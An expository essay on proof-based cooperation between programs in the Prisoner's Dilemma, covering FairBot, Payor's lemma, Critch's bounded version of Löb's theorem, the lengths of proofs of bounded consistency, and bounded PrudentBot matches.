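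That reply is enough if all the agents use the same system, but not if their systems differ in strength. Suppose A uses PA+1, B and C use PA, and C always defects. PA proves that C defects, so it could prove E only if it were inconsistent. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, and therefore that E has no proof in PA. PA+1 then proves □E → E, so A cooperates with a defector. The theorem is unaffected, because C does not meet the third condition, but A is exploitable. A FairBot that uses PA+1 would still be unexploitable.

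### A proof two worlds deep

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) proves the two-player case with possible worlds. The post appeared in March 2026 and calls its program the "Payorian FairBot". If A and B are two such programs, their rules are

A ↔ □(□A → B) and B ↔ □(□B → A),

where □ again means provability in a single system. Each program cooperates if it can prove that its own provable cooperation would be met with cooperation.

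As before, □p is true at a world if p is true at every world below it. Suppose A defects at some world w.

1. A's boxed condition is false at w, so there is a world u below w where □A is true and B defects.
2. B defects at u, so there is a world v below u where □B is true and A defects.
3. But □A is true at u, so A cooperates at every world below u, including v. This is a contradiction.

So A cooperates at every world, and by the same argument so does B. The post interprets u as A's simulation of B, in which A asks what B will do if there is a proof that A cooperates. World v is the simulated B's simulation of A. There is no infinite regress, because A's cooperation is already given at u.

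An earlier proof by the same author, for the same match between the original FairBots, went four worlds deep and required adding Löb's auxiliary sentence by hand. Without that sentence, the argument never reaches a contradiction at any particular depth. A defects because B defects at some lower world, B defects there because A defects at a world lower still, and so on. The argument ends only because no chain of worlds in provability logic goes down forever, a property that corresponds to Löb's theorem. The method of numbered worlds relies on this property by starting at world 0.

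In August 2026, *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* restated the rule in terms of betrayal. A player *betrays* an opponent by defecting even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. A fair player defects if and only if it is possible, meaning not provably false, that the opponent betrays it. Mutual cooperation then takes two steps:

1. A fair player never betrays anyone. If there is a proof that the opponent cooperates, then the opponent provably doesn't defect, so it provably doesn't betray the fair player. The fair player therefore cooperates.
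2. A player who knows that the opponent is fair can work this out. If the player is also fair, it cooperates.

Unlike the Löbian proof, this is an argument a player could follow while making the decision. Oddly, as came up in the comments, betrayal isn't entirely the opponent's choice. The opponent decides whether to defect, but it can betray a player only if there is a proof that this player cooperates.

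### The same FairBot

The March post presents the Payorian FairBot, A, as a new program, but its author had not tried it against DefectBot. DefectBot never cooperates, so □A → B reduces to "there is no proof that A cooperates", and A cooperates if and only if S proves that no such proof exists. A should obviously defect, but when the author tried to prove this in the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the proof needed the assumption that S is consistent, as it does for the original FairBot.

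The match against DefectBot comes out the same because the two programs follow the same rule. The March post claimed to have a second kind of FairBot. Its author corrected that claim on 18 July 2026 in a follow-up titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*, but the proof of cooperation still stands. *Is there only one FairBot?* makes "same" precise. For any sentences A and B of arithmetic, PA proves A ↔ □(□A → B) if and only if it proves A ↔ □B.

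A comment on Critch's post had already given one half of this equivalence in 2023. Start from Payor's rule, A ↔ □(□A → B):

1. A → □A. A cooperates only if a certain proof exists, and by internal necessitation S can then prove that it exists. So S can prove that A cooperates.
2. A → □□A. Internal necessitation, from line 1.
3. A → (□□A → □B). Distribution, applied to A's rule.
4. A → □B. From lines 2 and 3.
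5. □B → A. If S proves B, it also proves □A → B, so A cooperates.

Lines 4 and 5 together are FairBot's rule. Line 4 also shows that A is unexploitable if S is sound, because A cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate. This proof that A is unexploitable doesn't use Löb's theorem, but it does use one rule, internal necessitation, that isn't needed to prove cooperation with Payor's lemma.

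The other half starts from FairBot's rule, A ↔ □B, and shows that □(□A → B) implies A. Under FairBot's rule, □A is equivalent to □□B, and □B implies □□B. So if S proves □A → B, it also proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B. FairBot therefore cooperates. Proving the two definitions equivalent thus still takes Löb's theorem, as the August post says, even though the cooperation proof no longer does.

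Before the correction, the author had also proposed a PrudentBot in the same style, with no DefectBot and no PA+1. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate given a proof that PrudentBot cooperates, and would defect given a proof that PrudentBot defects. Against FairBot, the first case is trivial. In the second, FairBot would still cooperate if there were also a proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so PrudentBot has to rule out having both proofs, which would amount to S proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore defects against FairBot, and FairBot defects in return. The author concluded that the problem seemed fatal and that it helped explain why the original PrudentBot needs PA+1.

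### Payor's other constructions

*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) offers five related designs. In the first, A cooperates if and only if it can prove "if A cooperates, then B cooperates", and B cooperates if it can prove that A does:

A ↔ □(A → B) and □A → B.

A's rule is CIMCIC's without the length limit, and B could be FairBot. A cooperates only if a suitable proof exists, so A → □A, as in the previous argument. With B's rule, this gives A → B. S has now proved the sentence that A searches for, so both cooperate. Payor noted that this approach is flawed because B has to know that A will cooperate only for reasons that B can verify.

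Payor later added to the post that the constructions might be closer to simply using Löb's theorem than they first seemed. This is true of at least the first one. The argument that turned Payor's rule into FairBot's also works with A → B in place of □A → B, so A is again FairBot.

### Belief and trust

If the programs are the same, the lemma cannot improve the outcome of any match between them. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (Demski, 2025) looks for other differences between the lemma and Löb's theorem. Demski calls □x *belief*, □x → x *reliability* and □(□x → x) *trust*, which is belief in one's own reliability. Trust implies belief by the internal form of Löb's theorem, and belief implies trust by line 2 of Payor's proof, so the two are equivalent in provability logic.

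The two results suggest different ways to bring about a good outcome x. An agent using Löb's theorem arranges that believing x makes x true, while an agent using Payor's lemma arranges that trust makes x true. The two approaches are the same as long as trust and belief are equivalent, but that equivalence depends on Löb's theorem.

Demski argues that Löb's theorem cannot hold for beliefs that come in degrees. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance of rain can have something like trust in her forecasts without becoming any more confident that it will rain. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt because it never moves from trust to belief, and *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (Demski, 2023) offers a version for probabilities.

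Demski also objects that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile, because a small difference in the strength of two agents' proof systems can prevent it. An agent that is nearly certain both systems are sound should hardly care which one it uses. The lemma doesn't solve this problem for programs that work by proof. PrudentBot still needs PA+1, and the group rule can make an agent with a stronger system exploitable.

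Payor's lemma also doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* observes that □x → x is harmful when x is bad, since the agent then brings x about just because it expects it. The commenter compares the lemma to an assurance contract, in which people promise to fund a project if enough others do too. Signing is easier than donating unconditionally, and the project is funded if everyone signs, but each person still has to judge whether it is worth funding.

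Critch's agents don't have to make that judgement, because their rule already specifies cooperation as the goal. Demski wanted a general procedure that would search for good outcomes in any decision problem, and sketched one by analogy with the Löbian approach. Demski wasn't sure that the analogy was right, or what the procedure should be when the agent has probabilities instead of proofs.

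## Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

The cooperation proofs so far, whether they use Löb's theorem or Payor's lemma, put no limit on proof length, and FairBot needs an oracle that no real computer could contain. According to MIRI's *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents*, some readers objected to this and worried that not all the results would carry over to finite computations. The worry is reasonable, because if every layer of proofs about proofs adds length, any limit might stop two programs that reason about each other from completing their proofs.

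Andrew Critch also doubted that programs with a limit would behave in the same strange ways. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls hearing this claim from several people but never seeing a satisfactory proof, and wondering whether nobody had written one up because the claim was false. The claim turned out to be true, and Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019), presents the theorem as a result about any proof system with limited resources, such as software that verifies other software.

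### Why the ordinary theorem does not apply

FairBot(k) is the version of FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k characters. The *bounded box* □ₖp is the sentence in the proof system S that means "p has a proof of at most k characters." Longer expressions for the length go in braces, as in □{2k}p.

Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)". S can prove □ₖp(k) → p(k) from the source code. Löb's theorem, however, requires a proof of □p(k) → p(k), where □ allows proofs of any length. This would mean that FairBot(k) cooperates with itself whenever p(k) has a proof, however long, but FairBot(k) checks only proofs of at most k characters.

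For any fixed k, S can prove □ₖp → p for every sentence p, even "0 = 1". Only finitely many texts have at most k characters. If one of them is a proof of p, then S proves p, and the conditional follows. If none of them is, S can check them all and prove that □ₖp is false, and the conditional follows again. Löb's theorem therefore fails if □ is simply replaced with □ₖ, because S can prove □ₖp → p for a particular k without proving p.

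For a particular k, S may therefore have to prove the conditional by checking every text of k characters, which can make the proof far longer than k. FairBot's source code allows a single proof of fixed length that covers every k. Critch's theorem requires such a proof, which is why its name includes the word "parametric".

### Why length is counted in characters

Critch measures proof length in characters so that a search through all proofs up to a given length is finite. A limit on the number of lines would still allow infinitely many proofs, because one line can hold a formula of any size.

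As Duclaux and colleagues point out, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so a limit on the proof's length also limits the sentence's. A sentence about FairBot(k) has to name the program, whose code contains the number k. The plainest notation for arithmetic writes k by applying "plus one" to zero k times. In that notation, the sentence alone would be longer than k characters, so no proof of it could fit within the limit. Critch's theorem therefore assumes a compact notation such as binary, in which k takes about lg k characters (lg is the base-2 logarithm), or 40 when k is a trillion.

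The match between FairBot(k) and CooperateBot shows the effect without any self-reference. S has a proof of some fixed length N that, for every k, CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot(k). Applying this result to a particular k adds about c·lg k characters to the proof, where c is a constant. FairBot(k) therefore cooperates when k is larger than N + c·lg k, which is true for all large enough k because k grows much faster than lg k. For smaller k, FairBot(k) may defect only because the proof is too long.

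Critch and colleagues illustrate the same point with CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. Ten characters are too few to prove that DefectBot defects, so CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets exploited. A billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, is enough, so with that limit CUPOD defects. FairBot, by contrast, cannot be exploited at any k if S is sound.

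### The parametric bounded theorem

Let p(k) be a formula with k as its only free variable. Let f be an increasing computable function that eventually exceeds every multiple of lg k. In its simplest form, the theorem says:

If ⊢ for all k > k₁, □{f(k)}p(k) → p(k),

then there is a number k₂ such that ⊢ for all k > k₂, p(k).

For FairBot, f(k) is k. Other programs need a smaller f(k), such as k/2, so that a proof of p(k) leaves room for a few more lines within the limit of k.

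Löb's original theorem is the case in which p does not mention k. If S proves □p → p, it also proves □{f(k)}p → p for every k, so by the bounded theorem S proves p. Taking p to be "0 = 1" yields a form of Gödel's second theorem. For any particular k, a consistent S can prove that no proof of at most k characters ends in a contradiction, but it cannot prove this for all k at once.

The condition on f, as Critch and colleagues word it in 2022, is too weak, because f(k) only has to exceed some positive multiple of lg k. If f(k) is a tenth of lg k, there isn't enough room even to write down p(k), so S can prove that □{f(k)}p(k) is false. The hypothesis then holds for every formula that mentions k, including "k is not equal to k".

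### What each rule costs

The proof of Löb's theorem used three rules for the box. In the bounded version, applying each rule adds characters to a proof, and the argument also needs a rule for moving from "for all k" to a particular k.

- **Necessitation.** If S has a proof of p with n characters, then S can prove □{n}p by checking that text.
- **Instantiation.** A proof that q(k) holds for all k has some fixed length N. A proof for one particular k takes about N + c·lg k characters.
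- **Distribution.** The proof of q is as long as the proofs of p → q and p together, plus the characters needed to write q.
- **Internal necessitation.** ⊢ □{a}p → □{e(a)}□{a}p. If p has a proof of a characters, then S can prove this fact in e(a) characters.

Critch calls e the *proof expansion function*. It accounts for the length needed to write out a given proof as data and then verify it step by step. In the general form of the theorem, e can be any increasing computable function, as long as f(k) eventually exceeds e(c·lg k) for every constant c. If f(k) = k, any polynomial e satisfies this condition, but e(a) = 2ᵃ does not, because 2^(c·lg k) = kᶜ, which is larger than k when c is more than 1.

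Critch and colleagues make four assumptions about S. It can express every computable function, it writes k in a number of characters proportional to lg k, and it allows abbreviations within proofs. The fourth assumption is that e(a) is at most a constant times a, because in realistic systems a computer can check a proof in time proportional to its length. This last assumption gives the theorem the simple form above.

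### The proof

The original proof used a sentence ψ equivalent to "if I am provable, then p". The bounded proof needs such a sentence for every k, and a version of the diagonal lemma with a parameter supplies them all from one formula:

⊢ for all k, ψ(k) ↔ (□{g(k)}ψ(k) → p(k)).

The construction is the same as before, except that the formula has a second variable, k, which stays free when the formula's own code number is substituted for the first. Since ψ is a single formula of fixed length, the length of ψ(k) grows only with the number of digits in k.

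It remains to choose two lengths. The first, g(k), is the limit on proofs of ψ(k), and the second, h(k), is the limit on texts that verify those proofs. They must satisfy three conditions:

- g(k) eventually exceeds N + c·lg k, whatever the constants N and c are.
- h(k) is at least e(g(k)).
- g(k) + h(k) + c·lg k is eventually less than f(k).

S proves each of the following lines for all sufficiently large k. For readability, the lines omit "(k)" after ψ, p, f, g and h. The constant c may differ from line to line.

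1. □{f}p → p. This is the supposition.
2. ψ ↔ (□{g}ψ → p). The parametric diagonal lemma.
3. □{c·lg k}(ψ → (□{g}ψ → p)). Necessitation and instantiation, from line 2.
4. □{g}ψ → □{g + c·lg k}(□{g}ψ → p). Distribution, from line 3.
5. □{g}ψ → □{h}□{g}ψ. Internal necessitation.
6. □{g}ψ → □{g + h + c·lg k}p. Distribution, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □{g}ψ → □{f}p. From line 6, once g + h + c·lg k is less than f.
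8. □{g}ψ → p. From lines 7 and 1.
9. ψ. From lines 8 and 2.
10. □{g}ψ. Necessitation and instantiation, from line 9, once g is large enough.
11. p. From lines 8 and 10.

The proof requires k to be sufficiently large in three places. Line 1 holds only for k above k₁. Line 7 requires f(k) to be large enough for the proof of p(k) built from the earlier lines. Line 10 requires g(k) to be large enough for the proof of ψ(k) that S has just completed. k₂ is the threshold above which all three conditions hold.

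The argument also avoids the regress at line 10. S proves line 9 for all large k with a single proof, whose length N doesn't depend on k. A larger budget leaves more room for the proof, which grows only by the extra digits of k. If the proof had to grow whenever the budget did, it might never fit.

Critch notes in *Part 4* that Pavel Pudlák's earlier work on bounded consistency statements almost gave a quick proof of the result for these agents, but it didn't quite apply because the agents often refer to the lengths of the proofs that others write about them. Most of Critch's work went into solving this problem.

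Only line 5 requires the extra proof length e. Payor's lemma doesn't use internal necessitation, so a bounded version of its proof avoids this extra length. Payor's group rule could still be unsafe as a replacement, because an agent that proved that the group has no short proof of cooperation would cooperate with a defector. The length limits would have to prevent that.

### How large is large enough?

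To compare the lengths, suppose that every constant is one, which is unrealistic, and that verifying a proof takes as many characters as the proof itself. Let f(k) = k = 2⁴⁰, which is about 1.1 trillion, so lg k is 40.

Let g(k) = (lg k)² = 1,600, which is well above 40. Verifying a proof of that length takes another 1,600 characters. If h(k) is the square root of k, it is about a million, far more than the verification requires. Together, g(k), h(k) and lg k come to about a millionth of the budget. In a real system the constants would be larger, perhaps much larger, but any fixed constants eventually become small relative to k as k grows.

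In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues replaced the assumption about verification with a theorem. They took S to be Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, for "cooperate" and "defect". They showed that if a sentence has a proof of *a* characters, S can prove that it does in a number of characters bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in *a*, and that S can prove this as a general rule. They checked the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The whole Lean project has about 159,000 lines, of which about 96,000 are for this step. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code.

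The other assumptions were easier to deal with. Peano Arithmetic can express every computable function, Duclaux and colleagues wrote numbers in binary, and they didn't need abbreviations.

The theorem still holds if the length of a verification is polynomial in the length of the proof, but the example then needs a far larger budget. With the constants again set to one, verifying a proof of a characters takes a¹⁶ characters. For g = 1,600 that is about 2¹⁷⁰ characters, which far exceeds the whole budget of 2⁴⁰. In general, if g(k) is (lg k)², verification takes (lg k)³² characters. This falls below k only when k is larger than about 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number, and no computer could write out a proof that long.

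FairBot(k) may cooperate with itself on a budget smaller than 2²⁵⁶. The theorem shows that degree 16 is enough for verification, but a lower degree may also be enough. The budget figure also depends on the choice of g, and with g(k) = 2·lg k the same calculation gives 2¹²⁸. The argument shows only that some short proof exists, so there may be a much shorter one unrelated to these estimates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that their thresholds exist but do not calculate them.

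### FairBot with a budget

The theorem applies directly to Bounded FairBot's match against itself. From the source code, S proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, which is the theorem's hypothesis with f(k) = k and k₁ = 0. So S proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k. The proof needs only a fixed number of characters plus a multiple of lg k, so it fits into the budget, and both copies find it and cooperate.

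When proofs are limited to k characters, whether two copies of FairBot cooperate depends on k. If k is small, both fail to find a proof and defect. FairBot(10), for example, defects against itself because ten characters are too few to state the required sentence, let alone prove it. If k is large, both cooperate, as they do when proof length is unlimited.

We cannot work out how FairBot(k) plays against itself by working up from smaller values of k, as one might with a repeated game. FairBot(k) looks for a proof about FairBot(k), so what FairBot(k − 1) does has no bearing on the match. Critch and colleagues give the same reason for CUPOD.

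Critch and colleagues concede that the proof may not satisfy the reader's intuition, because it is hard to connect ψ with anything the programs do. They conjecture that one could replace ψ with a proof that refers to itself:

1. This proof is a proof of C.
2. Therefore □C.
3. By assumption, □C → C.
4. Therefore C.

They posed this as an open problem in 2022 and have adapted it into a "cooperative affidavit" for two institutions. Each institution has already adopted policies that make it cooperate once it knows the other will. Representatives inspect both sides, attach their findings and sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. The document has no means of enforcement, but if the policies are as described, reading the prediction is enough to make both institutions cooperate. The hard part is the preparation, since a signed prediction would achieve nothing between institutions without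 such policies.

### Opponents with different code and different budgets

Bounded FairBot is less fragile than CliqueBot because it can cooperate with programs that aren't copies of itself. If its opponent is a FairBot with the same budget but written in another programming language, the theorem applies to the sentence "both programs cooperate", with f(k) = k/2. If that sentence has a proof that uses at most half the budget, the other half is left for each program to derive that its opponent cooperates.

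When two FairBots have different budgets, the one with the smaller budget may be unable to prove that the other cooperates. Let m be a billion, and let n be a number with more than a billion binary digits. Any sentence that writes out FairBot(n)'s code is longer than a billion characters, so FairBot(m) cannot prove that FairBot(n) cooperates, and FairBot(m) defects.

Critch solves this by giving the program a larger budget when its opponent's code is longer. If the code has ℓ characters, the program searches for proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters, where G is a fixed increasing function. A family of programs A(k) is *G-fair* if S proves this statement:

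For every k and every opponent, A(k) cooperates with the opponent if a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters shows that the opponent cooperates with A(k).

FairBot with the extra allowance is G-fair. Critch's second theorem concerns any two families A(k) and B(k), and it has three conditions:

- Both families are G-fair.
- For every constant c, e(c·lg k) is eventually less than k.
- For every constant c, G(ℓ) is eventually greater than e(c·ℓ).

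Under these conditions there is a threshold r such that A(m) and B(n) cooperate with each other whenever the budgets m and n are both larger than r, even if the budgets are not similar.

The argument again applies the bounded theorem to "both programs cooperate". A proof of this sentence has to contain both m and n, so the proof lengths grow with lg m + lg n. If n is much larger than m, the number m alone may not let A(m) search for long enough proofs. But B(n)'s code contains n, so it has at least about lg n characters, and the third condition ensures that G of that length is enough. The second condition covers the part of the proof length that comes from m.

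G-fairness is a broad condition because it requires a program to cooperate when it has a suitable proof but allows it to cooperate at other times too. For example, CooperateBot is G-fair, and so is a program that cooperates when either FairBot's condition or some other condition is met. PrudentBot's rule isn't G-fair, because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot even though it can easily prove that CooperateBot cooperates. G-fairness also doesn't protect a program from exploitation. FairBot is safe because it also defects when it has no proof.

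In *Part 4*, Critch describes the allowance as a small term. If e(a) is proportional to a, then G(ℓ) = ℓ² is enough, which is a million extra characters for an opponent of 1,000 characters. With the degree-16 bound, the proof needs something like G(ℓ) = ℓ¹⁷, or 10⁵¹ extra characters for the same opponent. A smaller allowance than the proof requires may be enough in practice.

The threshold r depends on the two families. The theorem doesn't give one budget at which FairBot cooperates with every G-fair program, since someone can always write an opponent whose behaviour takes longer to analyse. It does show that adding comments to a program, translating it, or giving the two programs very different budgets doesn't prevent cooperation.

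### An objection about infinite numbers

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that Critch's theorem and its proof might be correct but doubted that the theorem applied to real programs. The July 2016 note discusses the fourth version of the preprint. It states the limit on proof length in lines rather than characters, but this does not affect the objection.

According to Stevens, the problem is that a reasoner limited to the axioms of Peano Arithmetic cannot tell whether it is working in a non-standard model, which contains "infinite" numbers. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists, but in a non-standard model that threshold might be an infinite number. The statement "for all larger k" would then cover only infinite budgets, so two FairBots with any budget that a computer could use might still defect.

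Stevens illustrates a proof of infinite length with a sequence of sentences a₀, a₁, a₂, …, where a₀ is an axiom and each sentence implies the next. For any finite number k, one can prove the kth sentence by working through the earlier ones. A non-standard model also contains an object that counts as such a proof in the model for an infinite number K, although nobody could write it out.

This objection does not apply to later statements of the theorem. In 2022, Critch and colleagues specify that k₂ is an ordinary natural number (k₂ ∈ ℕ). They also move the claim that a threshold exists outside the statement that S proves, so S proves that p(k) holds for every k above a particular number that one could write down. In any model, the numbers above an ordinary k₂ include all larger ordinary numbers. Duclaux and colleagues go further and conclude that for every k above the threshold, p(k) has an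 actual proof of at most k characters. Lean has checked this version.

I don't think the objection was decisive against the fourth version either. In the formula that Stevens quotes from it, the threshold is already outside the part that S proves. Stevens makes the threshold infinite by reinterpreting the whole theorem inside a non-standard model, but the theorem is about actual numbers and texts. One could raise the same doubt about any mathematical result that holds "for all sufficiently large k". The program doesn't have to determine which model it is in, because it only examines strings of characters, and a string of at most k characters is never infinite when k is an ordinary number.

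The threshold is finite, but nobody has calculated it for any of these programs, and it may be too large for a computer to reach in practice.

### A short proof can take a long time to find

The budget k limits the length of a proof, not the work needed to find it. In the code Critch and colleagues give, the search tries every string of up to k characters and checks whether it is a proof. Their alphabet has 100 characters, so there are about 100ᵏ strings to check. At k = 10, which is too short for a useful proof, there are already about 10²⁰ strings, and a machine checking a billion a second would need about 3,000 years.

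For large k, the proof that FairBot(k) cooperates with itself has about N + c·lg k characters, so a search that tries shorter strings first would find it long before reaching strings of k characters. But the search would still have to try about 100ᴺ strings, and N is the length of a complete formal proof. When no proof exists, as in a match against DefectBot, the search has to try all the strings, whatever their order.

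Caspar Oesterheld argues that simulating the opponent is more efficient than searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues reply that a better search could avoid this inefficiency. In an extreme case, the programmer could put the proof of mutual cooperation first in the list, and both copies would find it and cooperate in a fraction of a second. The proof of the bounded theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search.

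That remedy works only for opponents the programmer has anticipated, and the details of the proof change with each program's implementation. A more general search would use heuristics like those in existing proof assistants. Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for such searches too, and they conjecture that two bounded FairBots running on an ordinary home computer could cooperate. But the theorem's hypothesis is that the program cooperates if a short enough proof exists, and a heuristic search might miss that proof. S would therefore also have to prove that the search finds the proofs the argument depends on.

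Duclaux and colleagues call an exhaustive search computationally impractical. They determine the outcome of each match by proving what the programs would do, without running the searches.

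## What a bounded prover can certify about its own searches

Two FairBots with large budgets cooperate because each can prove that a certain proof exists. Other matches depend on a search finding no proof. For example, FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot because no proof of at most k characters shows that DefectBot cooperates. To predict this defection, a program must prove that FairBot's search fails, and that proof may not fit within the program's own budget.

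### Proving that a search fails

If p has a proof of a characters, S can prove this by writing out the proof and checking it, and the length of S's proof is at most polynomial in a. If p has no proof of at most k characters, S can prove that □ₖp is false by checking every text of up to k characters, but the number of texts is exponential in k. A cleverer argument may give a much shorter *failure certificate*, meaning a proof that a search with budget k finds nothing. How short can a failure certificate be?

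Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that k characters are not always enough. AntiBot(k) plays against a copy of itself and searches for a proof of at most k characters that it plays D. It plays C if it finds one and D otherwise. Let d be the sentence "AntiBot(k) plays D".

1. Suppose d has a proof of at most k characters. AntiBot finds it and plays C, so d is false. This is impossible if S is sound.
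2. So the search fails, AntiBot plays D, and d is true.
3. S can show from the source code, in a few lines, that AntiBot plays D if its search fails. Adding these lines to a failure certificate gives a proof of d.
4. Every proof of d has more than k characters. The certificate is shorter than such a proof by a few lines at most, so it has about k characters or more.

AntiBot is a bounded analogue of the program V, which searches for a proof that V itself runs forever. S never proves that V runs forever. It does prove d, but every proof is too long for AntiBot to find.

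### Bounded consistency

AntiBot is contrived, but every failure certificate has a minimum length. From a contradiction, S can derive any sentence in a few more lines. So if S proves that some sentence has no proof of at most k characters, it can prove that no contradiction has a proof of slightly fewer characters. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction", which expresses *bounded consistency*. A failure certificate for a search with budget k is therefore at least about as long as a proof of Con(k).

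Proving that p has no short proof often takes little more work than proving bounded consistency. Suppose S can quickly prove that p is false. A proof of p would then lead to a contradiction within a few lines, so Con(n), for some n slightly larger than k, implies that p has no proof of at most k characters.

S proves Con(n) for every fixed n, because a finite check verifies it. In 1979 Harvey Friedman showed that the proof must have at least n^ε characters, where ε is a positive number that depends on the system, and asked whether polynomially many are enough. Pavel Pudlák later showed that they are, for a wide class of systems that includes Peano Arithmetic. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) explains both results.

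The lower bound uses a sentence δ(n) that is equivalent to "δ(n) has no proof of at most n characters". Like d, it is true, and every proof of it is longer than n. S can derive it from bounded consistency as follows:

1. Suppose δ(n) has a proof of at most n characters. S can then prove that it does, in e(n) characters, where e is the proof expansion function from the bounded form of Löb's theorem.
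2. That conclusion contradicts δ(n), which S has also proved. So S has a contradiction of about n + e(n) characters.
3. If there is no such contradiction, δ(n) has no proof of at most n characters, and so δ(n) is true.

This derivation is short, so a proof of bounded consistency up to n + e(n) needs almost n characters. If e(n) is n¹⁶, as in the bound Duclaux and colleagues proved, then ε is about 1/16. The resulting lower bound is very weak in practice. For proofs of up to 2⁴⁰ characters, or about a trillion, it only implies that the consistency proof needs at least about six characters.

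Pudlák reports a much better bound, on the order of n/(lg n)², for systems with a rule that lets a proof name an object with some property and then reason about it without restating the property. If the constant is one and n is 2⁴⁰, the bound is about 700 million characters.

For the upper bound, S can avoid checking every text by defining truth for sentences of at most n characters. It cannot define truth for all its sentences, but these are the only ones that a proof of at most n characters can contain. S then shows that the axioms among them are true and that the rules preserve truth, so every line of such a proof is true and none is a contradiction. This argument takes a number of characters polynomial in n, whereas the number of texts to check is exponential.

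The lower bound also gives another proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains. Suppose S had a single proof that Con(n) holds for every n. Applying it to a particular n would add only about lg n characters, so for large n the result would be shorter than the lower bound of n^ε allows, and therefore no such proof exists. Pudlák calls this an unnatural way to prove the theorem, but it shows that S can prove every instance of bounded consistency even though the proofs must keep getting longer.

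Neither bound is precise enough for a program with budget k. Duclaux and colleagues ask whether Con(n) has a proof whose length exceeds n by at most a term of the order of (lg n)², and they know of no answer as of November 2026. When n is 2⁴⁰, that allows roughly 1,600 extra characters if the constants are one. Pudlák also gives an upper bound proportional to n for some systems with finitely many axioms, but a proof of 2n characters would already be too long. That bound also doesn't cover Peano Arithmetic, which has infinitely many axioms.

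### Matches with a hinge

The results of some simple-looking matches depend on this open question. CUPOD(k) cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates with every program except CUPOD(k). It searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent's code is CUPOD(k), and defects only if it finds one.

Suppose CupodTrollBot(k) plays FairBot(k). FairBot is not CUPOD, so a sound system cannot prove that it is. CupodTrollBot's search for such a proof therefore fails at every budget k, and it cooperates. FairBot tries to prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which is true. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its search fails, so FairBot's proof must show that a search with budget k fails, and the whole proof can be at most k characters long.

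If a suitable proof fits within FairBot's search limit, both programs cooperate. If not, FairBot is still safe from exploitation, but it defects against a program that cooperates with it.

If FairBot finds a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates, a few more lines turn it into a proof of bounded consistency. CupodTrollBot cooperates only if "FairBot is CUPOD" has no proof of at most k characters, and this implies that no contradiction has a proof of at most slightly fewer characters. So if FairBot cooperates for all large k, the answer to the open question is yes.

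Duclaux and colleagues call the statement "FairBot's sentence has a proof of at most k characters" the *hinge* of this match. In general, a match has a hinge if two conditions hold for all large k:

- The result depends on whether a program finds a proof of a certain true sentence within its budget.
- If it does, then S proves its own consistency up to about k characters within about k characters.

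The *positive side* of the hinge is the case where the program finds the proof, and the *negative side* is the case where it does not. Twelve programs form 78 pairings, counting each program against itself. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of them, and the other nine have hinges. They report the negative side by default, but none of their theorems depends on this convention.

If CupodTrollBot compared the two source codes directly, it would make the same moves, but its decision would be a short calculation. FairBot could prove the result of that calculation with a large enough budget, so both programs would cooperate. Adding comments to an opponent's code or translating it into another programming language doesn't change FairBot's move, but replacing a direct comparison with a proof search might.

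The outcome of a match can depend on whether a program can prove that its own proof search fails, even if only one of the programs searches for proofs. DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and then makes the opposite move. FairBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot. To cooperate in return, FairBot has to prove that its own search in the match against DefectBot fails.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when CUPOD(k) plays CIMCIC(k), which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. They could rule out only the case where CUPOD defects and CIMCIC cooperates. According to Duclaux and colleagues, both programs cooperate if CIMCIC finds its proof. If CIMCIC finds no proof, it defects, and CUPOD also defects if it can prove within k characters that CIMCIC defects. Otherwise CUPOD cooperates and is exploited. These are the three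 cases that Critch and colleagues could not rule out, so the problem now depends on the length of consistency proofs.

### PrudentBot with a budget

PrudentBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The unbounded version needs PA+1 for the second proof.

Duclaux and colleagues define a bounded version that allows k characters for each proof and uses the same system S for both. For any particular k, S can prove that FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot, so the program doesn't need a stronger system, only a short enough proof. Raising k for both programs does not obviously help, because that also lengthens FairBot's search and the proof that FairBot defects.

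Six of PrudentBot's matches depend on hinges. The table gives the moves for all large k, with PrudentBot's move first. "No certificate fits" means every hinge in the match is on its negative side, and "certificates fit" means every hinge is on its positive side.

| Opponent | No certificate fits | Certificates fit |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC | D, D | C, C |
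| EBot | D, C | C, C |
| CUPOD | D, C | D, D |
| DIMDID | D, C | D, D |

EBot defects against any program that cooperates with DefectBot. It cooperates with other programs if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies their move. DIMDID defects if it proves that its own defection implies its opponent's.

The other eight results are the same on both sides:

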